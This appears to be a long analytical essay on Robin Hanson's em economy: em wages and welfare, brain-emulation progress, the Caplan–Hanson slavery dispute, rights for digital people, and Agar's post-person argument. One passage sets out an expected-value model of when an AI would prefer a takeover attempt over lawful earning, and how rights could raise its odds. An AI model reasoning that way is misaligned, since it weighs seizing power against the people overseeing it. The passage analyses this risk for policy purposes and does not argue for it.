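Hanson reminds readers who fear subsistence wages that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, lived at that level. Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear this about her child. The comparison also leaves out much of what made poor people's lives worth living. Many peasants had children, festivals and quiet winters, but Hanson expects ems to have few children because a child costs more than a copy of a trained adult.

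Hanson is more persuasive about what a subsistence wage would buy. Ems needn't feel hunger, illness or exhaustion, and a virtual palace costs little more to run than a virtual slum. Poverty would carry less shame because nearly everyone would be poor. The ems would also mostly be copies of people who like hard work. Before deciding to fight this world, he asks readers to consider how its typical residents would see it and what they would dislike about ours.

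But selection would favour ems who are willing to keep working, whether or not they enjoy it. In his 1994 paper Hanson predicted that the winners would "value life even when life is hard". An em who clings to a miserable life would take the same low wage as one who loves her life, and make just as many copies. The original lawyer's consent doesn't guarantee her copy a good life either. She may judge that a copy would have a good life at $5,000 a year, but the wage could fall to $1,000 after the copy exists.

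In a second post for Econlib, Caplan calls Hanson's future "very bright" for biological humans, who would be immensely rich, but says that ems, if conscious, would have lives that were "hard, if not hellish". He doubts that they would be conscious at all. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says this doubt was behind Caplan's main complaint about an early draft, that it paid too little attention to humans. Ems that feel nothing would simply be very good machines, but if ems do feel, trillions of them would be working at subsistence while a few billion humans lived on the proceeds.

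In his grim view of em life, Caplan assumes that employers would control ems with threats and pain, which would be hard to do if the ems could quit. He also asks why employers wouldn't copy the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Those ems would find their days less painful, but they would have little of the romance and religion that Hanson describes.

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that it is a mistake to guess an em's mood from its circumstances. The digital equivalent of drugs or surgery could adjust its mood directly, and in a free market the owners of capital would choose whichever mood made it most productive. Whether ems would be happy is then an empirical question about which mood gets the most work done. The em economy might be close to paradise if that mood is joyful eagerness,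 but far worse than any poverty in history if it is a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom imagines running flat out on a steep treadmill, with no break until death in 49 years.

Surveys are somewhat reassuring, since people around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. But Bostrom points out that cheerfulness may have evolved because it made people popular. If so, an employer who doesn't need popular workers could do without cheerful ones.

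Hanson's assumption that engineers couldn't redesign minds doesn't protect ems from this. Psychiatrists already change moods with drugs they only partly understand, and Hanson himself expects ems to accept small "tweaks", including ones that suppress sexual desire. Alexander suggests that an employer could go further, keeping its ems on a simulated stimulant that stopped their minds from ever wandering and controlling their sense of reward. He thinks that would be more abject than slavery. Even without such control, he compares the happy version of Hanson's world to *Brave New World*, which also has full employment and plenty to eat.

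Bostrom suggests giving ems an "escape hatch" into oblivion in case life became permanently worse than death. The hatch would give ems a real power to leave and would spare many of them such a life. But staying would not show that the remaining ems were happy. Ems who used the hatch would leave no copies, so the population would come to consist of those least inclined to use it.

### How close anyone is to emulating a brain

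Hanson guessed that emulation would take about a century. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the best survey of progress, distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it would probably make up the details. An emulation of her brain would either remember the holiday or report that it didn't.

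The first requirement is a wiring diagram, or connectome. Laboratories usually slice a dead brain into extremely thin sections, photograph them with electron microscopes and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next, after which people correct the errors. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm, which researchers published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives a rough idea of the cost of a whole brain:

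| Brain | Neurons | At $16,500 each | At $100 each | At $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | $5 million | $30,000 | $300 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $2.3 billion | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $1.2 trillion | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $1,400 trillion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

Even the $100 column underestimates the cost for mammals, whose neurons are larger and more tangled. Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the cost of correcting the errors at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the full price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. The price has halved roughly every five years since 1986, and at that pace it would reach a cent in the 2090s. Schons expects it to fall faster. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts the human correction work by a factor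 of about 80, and another technique swells brain tissue to twenty times its size so that cheaper light microscopes can image it.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how they behave. Scientists have had the worm's diagram for forty years and still can't emulate the worm. To learn how its neurons behave, they have to record them while the worm is alive, and the best recordings capture about half of the neurons for a few minutes. An emulation also has to change with experience, as a brain does when it learns.

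Work on the fruit fly shows how much wiring can do without learning. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a software copy of a fly's 139,255 brain neurons connected to a simulated body. It walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that it can't form a memory. By the autumn, *FPGAFly* (2026) described fitting a larger map, of 166,700 neurons, onto a single reprogrammable chip. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports that a fly's wiring can produce responses to its surroundings without training, while *The cyborg fly* (2026) found that reflexes survive in an engineered body but coordination needs stand-ins. An em lawyer would also need to form memories, because she couldn't do her job if she forgot the start of a contract before reaching the end.

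Human-scale work is much cruder. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), guessing the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain, so it would have to run 120,000 times faster to match a typical worker in Hanson's economy. Stanford has begun a project to build a digital twin of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that collecting the data will take five years and that questions remain about the plan's feasibility.

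Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Hanson's guess of a century was therefore reasonable. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains. They would not be copies of any one person, so they could supply workers without helping anyone survive.

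### What is left now that AI has come first

Hanson's serious mistake was about how soon AI would reach human level. In a talk that shares its title with his book, *The Age of Em*, Hanson explains that he asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, which implied that the whole task would take two to four centuries. Alexander objected in 2016 that Hanson had preferred these informal conversations to large surveys, which gave much earlier dates, and had not asked neuroscientists the same question about emulation. He added that engineers usually build a machine that does a job before they understand how nature does it, as the Wright brothers did with an aeroplane that didn't flap its wings.

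Alexander was right that AI built from scratch would come before brain emulation. AI systems now do many kinds of skilled work, while nobody has emulated even a worm. AI is also helping to build fly emulations. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* used Anthropic's Claude to write part of its code.

Emulation is unlikely to arrive before superintelligence. AI can speed up the analysis, but Schons doubts it will transform the whole process, because chemistry and physics determine how long it takes to prepare and image tissue. Even a superintelligence would probably want to succeed with a mouse before destroying a human brain by scanning it, and the work might well take a year or more. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to make advanced AI safer by giving it human patterns of thought, but has become less sure of this as AI has advanced.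 Others have hoped to copy trusted people and have the copies supervise AI. That would require a long halt in AI development, and partial discoveries about how brains learn might help AI companies well before anyone could copy a whole person.

Ems would also be expensive. Schons estimates that a human-scale simulation with the simplest kind of neuron would need about 20,000 GPUs. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each, an em would have to earn $40,000 an hour to survive, and any human lawyer could undercut her. If the price of computing keeps halving every sixteen months, as Kurzweil's figures suggest, her costs would fall to $200 an hour in about ten years and to $20 in about fifteen. By the 2040s she might compete with humans. But AI would probably be cheaper than she is, because it would run on the same chips without having to imitate every neuron.

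The economics of copying apply to AI programs too, and wages may fall sooner than with ems, because nobody has to volunteer for a brain scan or judge that a copy's life would be worth living. In a 1994 footnote, Hanson recommended the same financial precautions in case AI came first, and the main text compares having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself. Hanson was still presenting the em version to audiences this year in *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026), but its most important claim for people alive today is now that they will need to own something.

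Anyone who hopes to survive as an upload now faces a different danger from the one Hanson described. In his world, uploads could always find work but risked having to do it every waking hour. In a world where AI does the work better and more cheaply, nobody may want to hire them. Like Hanson's human retirees, they would need enough capital to pay for their own hardware. If running at human speed costs $1,000 a year, $25,000 invested at 4% would cover it, and $2,500 would cover running at a tenth of that speed. An upload with no savings would exist only as long as someone else was willing to pay.

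## Free workers or property: the Caplan–Hanson dispute and proposed rights for digital people

Whoever pays for an upload's hardware may expect to own the upload. In July 2016, Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued on their blogs about whether most ems (uploaded minds) would end up as property. Both treated this largely as an economic question of when an employer gains more from owning a worker than from hiring one.

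### Caplan's argument

Caplan expects a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that people evolved to care about other humans because it helped them cooperate, and that they care much less about anything else, so he doubts that courts would treat a program as a person. In a follow-up, *Robin's Turing Test*, he predicts that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters.

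Without legal protection, whoever pays for a scan decides whose brain to copy and what sort of world the copy wakes up in. Slave owners spent money frightening people into obedience, and some sent rebellious slaves to professional "breakers". An em's owner could avoid that expense by copying someone docile.

Caplan thinks an owner's only selfish reason to treat such a worker well is that he doesn't know what she can do. If a slave carpenter took nine days to build a chest, his owner couldn't tell whether the job was hard or the carpenter was dawdling, so it could make sense to reward him for working faster. An em's owner could find out by starting thirty copies of a programmer, telling them he will delete the slow ones, and timing the fastest. If she finished in six hours, he would give every later copy six hours and inflict pain on any who took longer.

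Caplan also sees no reason the arrangement would end. He thinks ems bred for docility, like farm animals, wouldn't rebel, and that treating them better would cost more as their numbers grew. His doubt that ems would be conscious doesn't affect this forecast, because an accurate emulation would give in to threats as the original person would, whether or not it felt pain.

### Hanson's four arrangements

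In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson replies that control over a person's pain, actions and income are separate property rights. Owners and workers have divided them in four main ways:

| Arrangement | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner directs the work closely, keeps the income and often uses pain | Galley rowing, mining, cotton picking |
| Mixed control | The worker decides many details, rarely suffers punishment and keeps some income or status | Domestic slaves, complex jobs |
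| Debt | The worker owes a fixed sum or a share of her income, but mostly chooses her own job and home | Sharecropping, many slaves in southern US cities |
| Ransom | The worker or her associates buy the rights back, often on credit | Slaves who bought their freedom |

Full control works best when an overseer can see and count the results, as when he weighs a day's cotton. He can't see whether a lawyer read a clause carefully, and a resentful lawyer could do a lot of damage. Hanson thinks most em jobs would be complex, so full control would be inefficient for most of them. Debt would give employers nearly everything else that slavery offers without hurting motivation as much.

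Caplan's counterexample is the Soviet nuclear scientists, who did brilliant work for a regime that could imprison or shoot them. But the regime also gave its leading scientists prizes, cars and country houses, which makes their situation closer to control by both threats and rewards.

Hanson's historical evidence is weaker. He writes that slaves made up about 10% of the population in the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrects this to between 25% in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. Hansen also points out that well-developed credit markets financed slave purchases, so a shortage of credit is a less likely reason that plantation slavery did not turn into debt. Hanson favors another explanation, that plantation slaves produced more when their owners threatened them with pain.

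Ems could be copied without years of upbringing, which would also remove one of the historical limits on slavery. Hanson explains that raising a slave from birth was usually a poor investment because it took many years and interest rates were high, so most slaves were adults captured in war.

Hanson answers Caplan's point about docility by saying that submissive people tend to be neurotic and neurotic people are less productive. He found no data on whether slave buyers valued docility. But his own summary of slave prices in the South shows that buyers paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, which is at least part of what Caplan means by docility.

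### One enslaved em is enough

Hanson expects the first ems to be well-paid people at the peak of their careers. In *Caplan Debate Status* he adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless someone killed these people against their will, they would consent to a scan only if they expected decent treatment. Their consent protects them only as long as whoever holds the file treats them as promised. A scanning company might go bankrupt and sell its files to a buyer who had promised nothing. A dying man might also accept terms that a healthy one would refuse.

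Hanson concedes that the supply of volunteers matters little, because if slavery is legal and "even one productive em is enslaved", copies of that em could fill a whole slave sector.

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer qntm, is about such an em. It is written as an encyclopedia article on the first working scan of a human brain, that of Miguel Acevedo. Courts rule that he has no right to restrict its use, so people copy it freely and put the copies to work. Later scans are better at some jobs, but his stays popular because it wakes up cheerful and cooperative, unaware of what has happened since. The article explains, in the flat tone of a technical manual, how to get work out of it. The story shows how Caplan's first two premises, laws that don't protect ems and a willing mind, could produce slavery with hardly any need for threats, though as fiction it is no evidence that this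 would happen.

### What an owner could take from a worker at subsistence

Caplan argues that slaves earn their owners more than free workers would because free workers can threaten to quit. This is true when wages are high. In week 16 of the earlier example, the owner of an em lawyer could have kept $93,000 of the lawyer's annual pay after covering running costs. By week 27, nothing would have remained after those costs.

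A reader commenting on Hanson's post made this point by citing Evsey Domar, an economist who linked slavery and serfdom to scarce labour. If an em earns only 0.1% more than she costs to run, guarding her is worthwhile only if it costs less than that surplus. For an em lawyer who costs $1,000 a year to run, the surplus is one dollar a year. A guard with the same running cost would have to watch a thousand lawyers for the owner to break even.

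The same reader noticed that copying offers a way around this. An owner could raise one em under constant punishment and then make copies that share her fear. If raising her this way cost $1 million and he made a million copies, he would have spent a dollar on each. If the original were naturally docile, he might not need the punishment.

So wages are too low for owners to profit by taking an em's pay, but slavery would still be profitable if it made ems work better. Margins are so thin that if coerced ems produced just 1% more than free ems on the same hardware, their owners could charge less for their work than free ems need to live on, while owners whose ems produced 1% less would go bankrupt.

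Caplan's tests would help owners most with jobs that ems do over and over. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubts that most work is uniform enough. He adds that if ems ran at a thousand times human speed, a human owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for about three of their years at a time, like the crews of the longest sea voyages a few centuries ago. Other ems would have to supervise them, and McCluskey expects those supervisors to sympathise with the workers.

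An owner could instead give several copies the same new task and compare their results. Giving one task in a hundred to ten copies would add 9% to his costs, far more than he could recover from workers near subsistence. The copies might also reason alike and all decide to hold back.

Hanson therefore has the better case for complex work in an established em economy, and Caplan for its first few months, when an owner could take $93,000 a year from one lawyer and easily afford to guard her. Legislators would have very little time to react. Docility is a danger in both periods, because a mind chosen for obedience might never use a legal right to quit.

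### Protecting people who live in software

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the term "digital people" for detailed simulations of particular people in virtual environments. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he argues that whoever controls such an environment could have almost unlimited control over the person in it. If server owners could run anything on their servers, they could copy anyone, experiment on the copies and force them to work. They could also publish the files so that every other server owner could do the same.

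The same control could make the threats Caplan describes impossible. If the software can't send a digital person the signals that correspond to a punch or a burn, nobody in her world can hurt her that way. Her safety then depends on who can change the software.

In a companion piece, *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky imagines regulators who act before the technology arrives. Digital people have full legal rights in his scenario, so neither their creators nor the server company own them. The main protections are:

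- Each new digital person has a prepaid contract that keeps her running until at least 100 years after her biological original was born, if she wants that.
- She knows that she is digital and how to contact people who matter to her situation.
- Her first environment contains no violence or suffering, and she starts with some money in a bank account.
- The company can't make significant changes to her environment without her consent, and must stop running her if she asks.
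- Copies have the same protections and owe their creators nothing.

The contract would need to specify speed as well as time. Someone scanned at 60 would be entitled to forty years, but if run at a thousandth of human speed, she would experience only about two weeks. The company may switch her off when the contract ends, so to continue she would need money and another company willing to run her.

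The rule that copies owe nothing would change the em economy more than Karnofsky mentions. Investors would have little reason to pay for a copy who didn't have to repay them. A 40-year-old who wanted a copy of herself would have to pay for sixty years of its running time. At $1,000 a year, that would cost $60,000, or about $23,000 up front if the money earned 4% a year. Far fewer people would make copies, and wages would fall much more slowly. Like Bostrom's tax on outsourcing, though, the rule would be hard for one country to maintain alone.

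Karnofsky also warns that digital societies could become permanent. A ruler with access to the source code could program the environment to reset whenever he was about to lose power. People outside could still break into the server or destroy it, but it might be light-years away from anyone who cared. The same technique could guarantee basic rights forever. Karnofsky thinks the outcome could be very good or very bad, and that how people first set up these societies might determine which.

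Permanence makes early mistakes more harmful, even when they look fair. For example, if every running copy had one vote and one person's copies doubled daily, they would outnumber all the voters in an American presidential election within a month.

### Rights that might help an AI take over

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse discuss the voting problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They see a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. They also raise the possibility of a right to wages and a right not to be tortured. Without protection from torture, blackmailers might threaten to hurt a digital copy of someone's child.

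Two of their proposals address problems specific to digital life. One is a right to leave permanently, with a ban on reloading anyone who has objected to being reloaded. Without that ban, Bostrom's "escape hatch" would be useless, because an employer could restart an em from a file saved before she used it. The other is a possible ban on simulating any living person without consent. If scanning destroys the brain, the original is already dead, so the ban would have to cover the dead as well.

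MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest minimum standards for the minds that people may create. A sentient digital mind should be able to express its interests accurately, refuse a task for good reasons, and say that it wants to leave. These standards address Caplan's point about docility better than a right to property does, but they would be hard to enforce because companies would have reasons to train minds to prefer servitude or deny that they can feel. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such minds to factory-farmed chickens, which breeders have selected to grow about four times as fast as chickens did in the 1950s.

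They don't want to grant digital minds as many rights as possible, because some will be AIs with goals of their own, and rights would give those AIs money and legitimate power that could make a takeover easier. But an AI that can pursue its goals openly has less reason to deceive people or seize power.

Suppose an AI values what it could earn lawfully at 10 and control of everything at 100. If a takeover attempt has a 5% chance of success, it is worth 5, so the AI does better by earning lawfully. If the chance is 20%, the attempt is worth 20 and becomes the better option. Rights increase the AI's lawful earnings, but they also give it resources that improve its chance of a successful takeover, so whether they make people safer depends on which effect is larger. An emulated human poses less danger because her motives are familiar, but fast copying could still give one ambitious person enormous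 power.

### What experts expect and legislators are doing

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. A digital mind, in their definition, is any computer system capable of subjective experience, whether an AI or a brain simulation. The answers about society describe the world ten years after someone creates the first one:

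| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Chance that someone creates one by 2050 | 50% |
| Share of citizens who would support basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Share who would support civil rights, such as self-ownership | 30% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would demand legal protection | 80% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 would demand civil rights | 70% |
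| Chance that their rights would be among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |
| Their welfare on balance, from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive) | 5 |
| A ban on creating them until 2040, from 1 (bad) to 7 (good) | 5 |

If half of all citizens favoured protection, people would be more sympathetic than Caplan expects. But some participants pointed out that many people condemn factory farming but still buy its products. Participants were only slightly optimistic about welfare, with a mean of 4.4, and 15 of the 67 skipped the question. Support for a temporary ban was clearer, since only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad.

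Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The questions about society also assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, created by 2040. People might sympathize more with an emulated grandmother who remembered her grandchildren than with an AI. Participants noted that the distinction between human and digital rights might hardly matter if most humans eventually became digital.

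American legislators are moving the other way. According to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), at least nine state legislatures have introduced or passed laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. In April, both houses of Tennessee's legislature passed a bill excluding AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

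One motive for laws denying AI personhood is to stop companies from avoiding responsibility by blaming their AI, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. That is a reasonable aim, but a legislature could make companies liable for what their systems do without ruling on whether those systems can feel.

The bills are about AI, but their wording could also cover people who upload. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from personhood, and its definition of AI includes software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which would seem to cover a brain emulation. Legislators could amend such a law once emulation became possible, but until they did, an uploaded woman couldn't own the savings she needed for her hardware. A human trustee could hold the money for her, but if he spent it on himself, she would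 have no standing to sue.

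## Augmented and unaugmented people in one society: Nicholas Agar's warning and its critics

Uploads might end up with too few rights, but the philosopher Nicholas Agar worries about people who enhance themselves so radically that they deserve more than everybody else. In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, he argued that radical enhancement would threaten those who went without it, and he later developed this into an argument about moral status. One of Vinge's reviewers had feared a "sinister elite", but in Agar's argument ordinary people suffer even though enhanced people treat them only in ways that morality permits.

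### Whether anything could rank above a person

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, and the more it matters, the higher its status. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) explains that raising a being's status gives it a stronger claim to good treatment and more protection from harm. If engineers gave a sheep a human mind, eating it would be wrong. He calls a being with higher moral status than ordinary persons a "post-person". Not every posthuman would be a post-person. Someone who stays fit until the age of 500 is posthuman but doesn't obviously matter more than his neighbours.

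The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that post-persons are probably impossible. He favours a view, drawn from Kant, that a person is a being who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and answer to them. Everyone who can do this has the same status, however well they do it. Killing a judge is no worse than killing a teenager, even if the judge reasons better. Buchanan therefore expects that a being who reasoned far better than any human would be an enhanced person, not a post-person.

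Agar replies with a distinction he takes from Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher. A threshold is strong if no improvement beyond it makes any difference, and weak if only a large improvement does. Language schools use weak thresholds, since students in an intermediate Spanish class vary in ability, but one who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Personhood might likewise cover the whole present range of human ability and still leave room for a higher status above it.

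Agar argues that such a class probably exists because people already recognise three levels of status. A rock has none, a sheep has some, and a person has more. He thinks the levels are unlikely to stop at present humans, since the ability to reason about action could improve without limit. He compares his argument to the search for life on other planets, which has one known case to go on, while his argument has three.

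Three cases are very few, and they don't lie on a single scale. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and people differ from sheep because they can answer for their actions. If each higher level of moral status requires a new kind of capacity, having much more of the old ones gives no reason to expect a fourth level. Agar thinks there could be a further capacity that humans can't describe, because anyone who really understood it would already have it. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar suggestion, comparing humans to sea turtles, which could never understand cryptocurrency. He writes that people who think only one capacity matters can dismiss this possibility, but those who think several matter have no clear reason to assume that humans have them all.

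Agar thinks ordinary people couldn't judge how much enhanced beings matter, so he would have them defer to enhanced beings who are sincere, much as he accepts from mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1. But mathematicians gain nothing from that result and can show anyone the proof. Enhanced beings would be judging their own importance, for reasons that nobody else could check. Their sincerity wouldn't show that they were right, since many slave owners also sincerely believed in their own superiority.

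Buchanan's threshold also needs defending. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, cites an objection by the philosopher Stan Husi. On Buchanan's view, losing a little rationality can drop a being out of the top class, while gaining any amount makes no difference, and it is hard to see why. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes the general difficulty of justifying any line that gives beings just above it so much more than those just below. Agar has two such lines to justify.

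Buchanan can at least explain why a being needs the ability to reason to have full moral status, but doesn't gain a higher status by reasoning better. People owe reasons instead of force to any being that can respond to reasons, and a more intelligent being doesn't need more than that. This makes his view more plausible than Agar's, although he can't rule out that some capacity nobody has thought of would confer a higher status.

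### Sacrifices that post-persons could justify

Even persons don't have absolute protection against being sacrificed for others. The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives the example of a few nuclear workers whose deaths would stop a reactor from destroying a town, and most people would accept that sacrifice. If post-persons had stronger protection, it would take more lives to justify sacrificing one of them, so ordinary people would be sacrificed first. Emergencies like this are rare, so ordinary people might accept the risk in return for the better medicine and science that enhanced minds could bring.

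Agar worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice brings a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. Researchers may not kill a person to cure others, but they do kill monkeys to find treatments for people. Agar considers whether persons are protected because they can reason, in which case they would keep that protection after post-persons arrived, or because they are the highest-ranking creatures around, in which case they would lose it. He prefers the second explanation because higher-ranking beings may use lower-ranking ones everywhere else, as when people feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys. He adds that ordinary people might make ideal subjects for research into post-persons' diseases because the two are so closely related.

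He doesn't expect ordinary people to get much in return either. Monkeys have helped research into Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would treat a monkey with an expensive new therapy while human patients were waiting. The post-persons would be doing nothing wrong, so ordinary people could complain only about whoever had created the post-persons. Since nobody has a duty to create beings with such demanding needs, he concludes that nobody should risk it.

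The argument depends on Agar's choice between the two explanations, and his evidence doesn't favour either. Monkeys rank below people and can't reason about duties, and either fact could explain why people think it acceptable to experiment on them. If the explanation is monkeys' inability to reason about duties, ordinary people have nothing to fear from post-persons who behave well.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but not that creating them would be wrong. Humans make monkeys worse off partly through frequent mistreatment, but Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The fair comparison is with monkeys in a world where humans treated them justly, and justice might require generous compensation. Suppose an ordinary person has a 1% chance of dying in a given year. If post-persons' medicine halved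 that risk and lawful sacrifice added 0.1 percentage points, her total risk would be 0.6%, lower than before.

Douglas also thinks that creating post-persons could be justified even if ordinary people lost by it. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add humans to a world of animals. The animals would be worse off, but it isn't clear that adding humans would be wrong, because many of the humans would have rich lives. Creating post-persons by enhancing existing people would also benefit those people by giving them stronger protection. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) likewise objects that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons.

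Ordinary people may reasonably reply that they are in the position of the animals, not the observer. That gives them a reason to want a say in the decision, though no evidence about who has the higher status.

### Gray's reversal

Gray argues that radical enhancement would lower a being's moral status. He expects enhanced people to control their own mental states directly. Doctors already treat depression and Parkinson's disease with electrodes in the brain, and one long-term heroin user reported that his cravings rose and fell with the settings. Scientists have also changed how mice feed and hunt by switching on particular neurons with light. With a much more precise version of this technology, a woman could calm herself before an operation and block the pain during it.

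Gray then proposes that a being's status depends on its vulnerability, so the more easily it can be harmed, the more protection it deserves. Suppose two hospitals can each supply an organ for a patient, but only one uses anaesthetics. It would be better to take the organ from the anaesthetised donor, who won't suffer, and an enhanced donor is like that one. For the same reason, ordinary passengers should board the lifeboats of a sinking ship first, because enhanced passengers can switch off their fear of drowning and the pain of icy water. The enhanced passengers would also have had more experience in the same number of years.

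But these cases show only that ordinary people would suffer more. An enhanced passenger who drowns calmly still loses the rest of her life. Gray mentions Jo Cameron, who at 71 had felt very little pain or anxiety and compared childbirth to a tickle. His account seems to imply that she matters less than other women. He can answer that status changes only when vulnerability falls in many ways at once, but it would be strange if feeling less pain counted against her at all.

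His closing warning, which is better than his theory, is that unenhanced people should be less afraid of how the enhanced will regard them than of how they will regard the enhanced. He expects enhanced people to be patient colleagues, since they could switch off boredom and irritation. An employer might see the same ability as a reason to give them the dullest and most dangerous work, which would make the enhanced the subjugated ones.

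### One generator and six lives

After a flood, a hospital's only generator can power either five ventilators or the computer that runs Vera, an upload who has expanded her mind far beyond any human's. Each ventilator keeps one ordinary patient alive. Vera has no backup, so losing power would kill her.

| View | Who gets the power | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood is the highest status | The five, if numbers count | All six matter equally |
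| Post-persons rank higher, and Vera is one | Vera, if she counts for more than five persons | Her status outweighs their number |
| Status depends on vulnerability | The five | She can switch off her fear and they can't |
| Equal interests count equally | Vera, if she has more to lose | 1,000 years of her life against 5 × 40 = 200 of theirs |

Buchanan takes the first view. Equal status alone doesn't fully settle the case, because someone who refuses to add up lives might toss a coin to give everybody an even chance. Agar and Douglas could both accept the second row, but would disagree about whether anyone should have created Vera. Neither says how many persons a post-person would be worth, but the number could be large, since few hospitals would let a human die to save even fifty monkeys.

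The last row shows that ordinary people could lose even if nobody has higher moral standing than they do. If Vera has a thousand good years ahead of her, she has more at stake than all five patients together. Schwitzgebel notes that utilitarians put humans before mice for this reason, while giving both equal standing in principle.

Suppose instead that Vera is safe and wants the generator to finish research that would cure a mild defect in her memory. This is one of Agar's supreme opportunities. Buchanan would forbid her to switch off the ventilators, and Gray would give the patients even stronger protection. Weighing interests equally would also favour the patients, since five lives matter far more than a slightly better memory. Only the view that post-persons rank higher might allow her to switch off the ventilators, if the gap between post-persons and people were as large as the one between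 people and monkeys.

Vera could also divide herself into six copies, each running at a sixth of her speed on the same power, and point out that six lives outnumber five. Schwitzgebel describes a "fission-fusion monster" that splits into a hundred copies and later merges again, and doubts that it counts as any definite number of people. The hospital could refuse to count copies made after the flood, but that would encourage her to split beforehand.

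### Power without a higher status

Moral status, which determines what others owe someone, is different from power over them. A king has the same moral status as his subjects but can have them killed. A post-person on a locked server might have a higher moral status than anyone alive and be unable to stop a technician from deleting her. A society could therefore reject everything Agar says about status and still end up ruled by an augmented minority.

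Power would also make false claims to status easier to sustain. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) describes a worry from one of Agar's later books that ordinary scientists would recognise the authority of enhanced science without understanding its conclusions. Voters and judges would be in the same position. If an enhanced government claimed that its members mattered more for reasons only they could understand, nobody else could show that the claim was wrong.

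Buchanan himself worries about exclusion. Enhanced people might develop ways of cooperating that ordinary people couldn't join, just as people who know only the card game Go Fish can't join a game of bridge. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, points out that adults already keep children out of politics and run democracies that some cognitively disabled people can't understand. Enhanced people might claim a similar right to introduce arrangements too complex for everyone else. But ordinary people couldn't avoid these arrangements the way they can avoid a bridge game, because nobody can opt out of the laws of the country they live in.

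Speed could make an early lead permanent. If a minority thinks a hundred times faster than everyone else, a week's notice of a new law gives it the equivalent of nearly two years to prepare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical twentieth century in which events happen at ten times their real pace. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote after the real crisis that with only twenty-four hours to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course. People who think at human speed would face such pressure constantly, while the faster minority would have time to consider every move.

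Copying could remove an even older check on rulers. A dictator needs thousands of officers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or join a plot. In a 2010 paper on brain emulation and what he calls superorganisms, Carl Shulman considers groups of copies that share goals so completely that each will accept deletion for the good of the group. A ruler could test one emulated officer for loyalty, save her at that moment and copy her. Fourteen doublings would produce more than 16,000 officers. If experience began to change their minds, the ruler could replace them with fresh copies from the saved file. The tests would have to be good, because every copy would share any flaw in the original.

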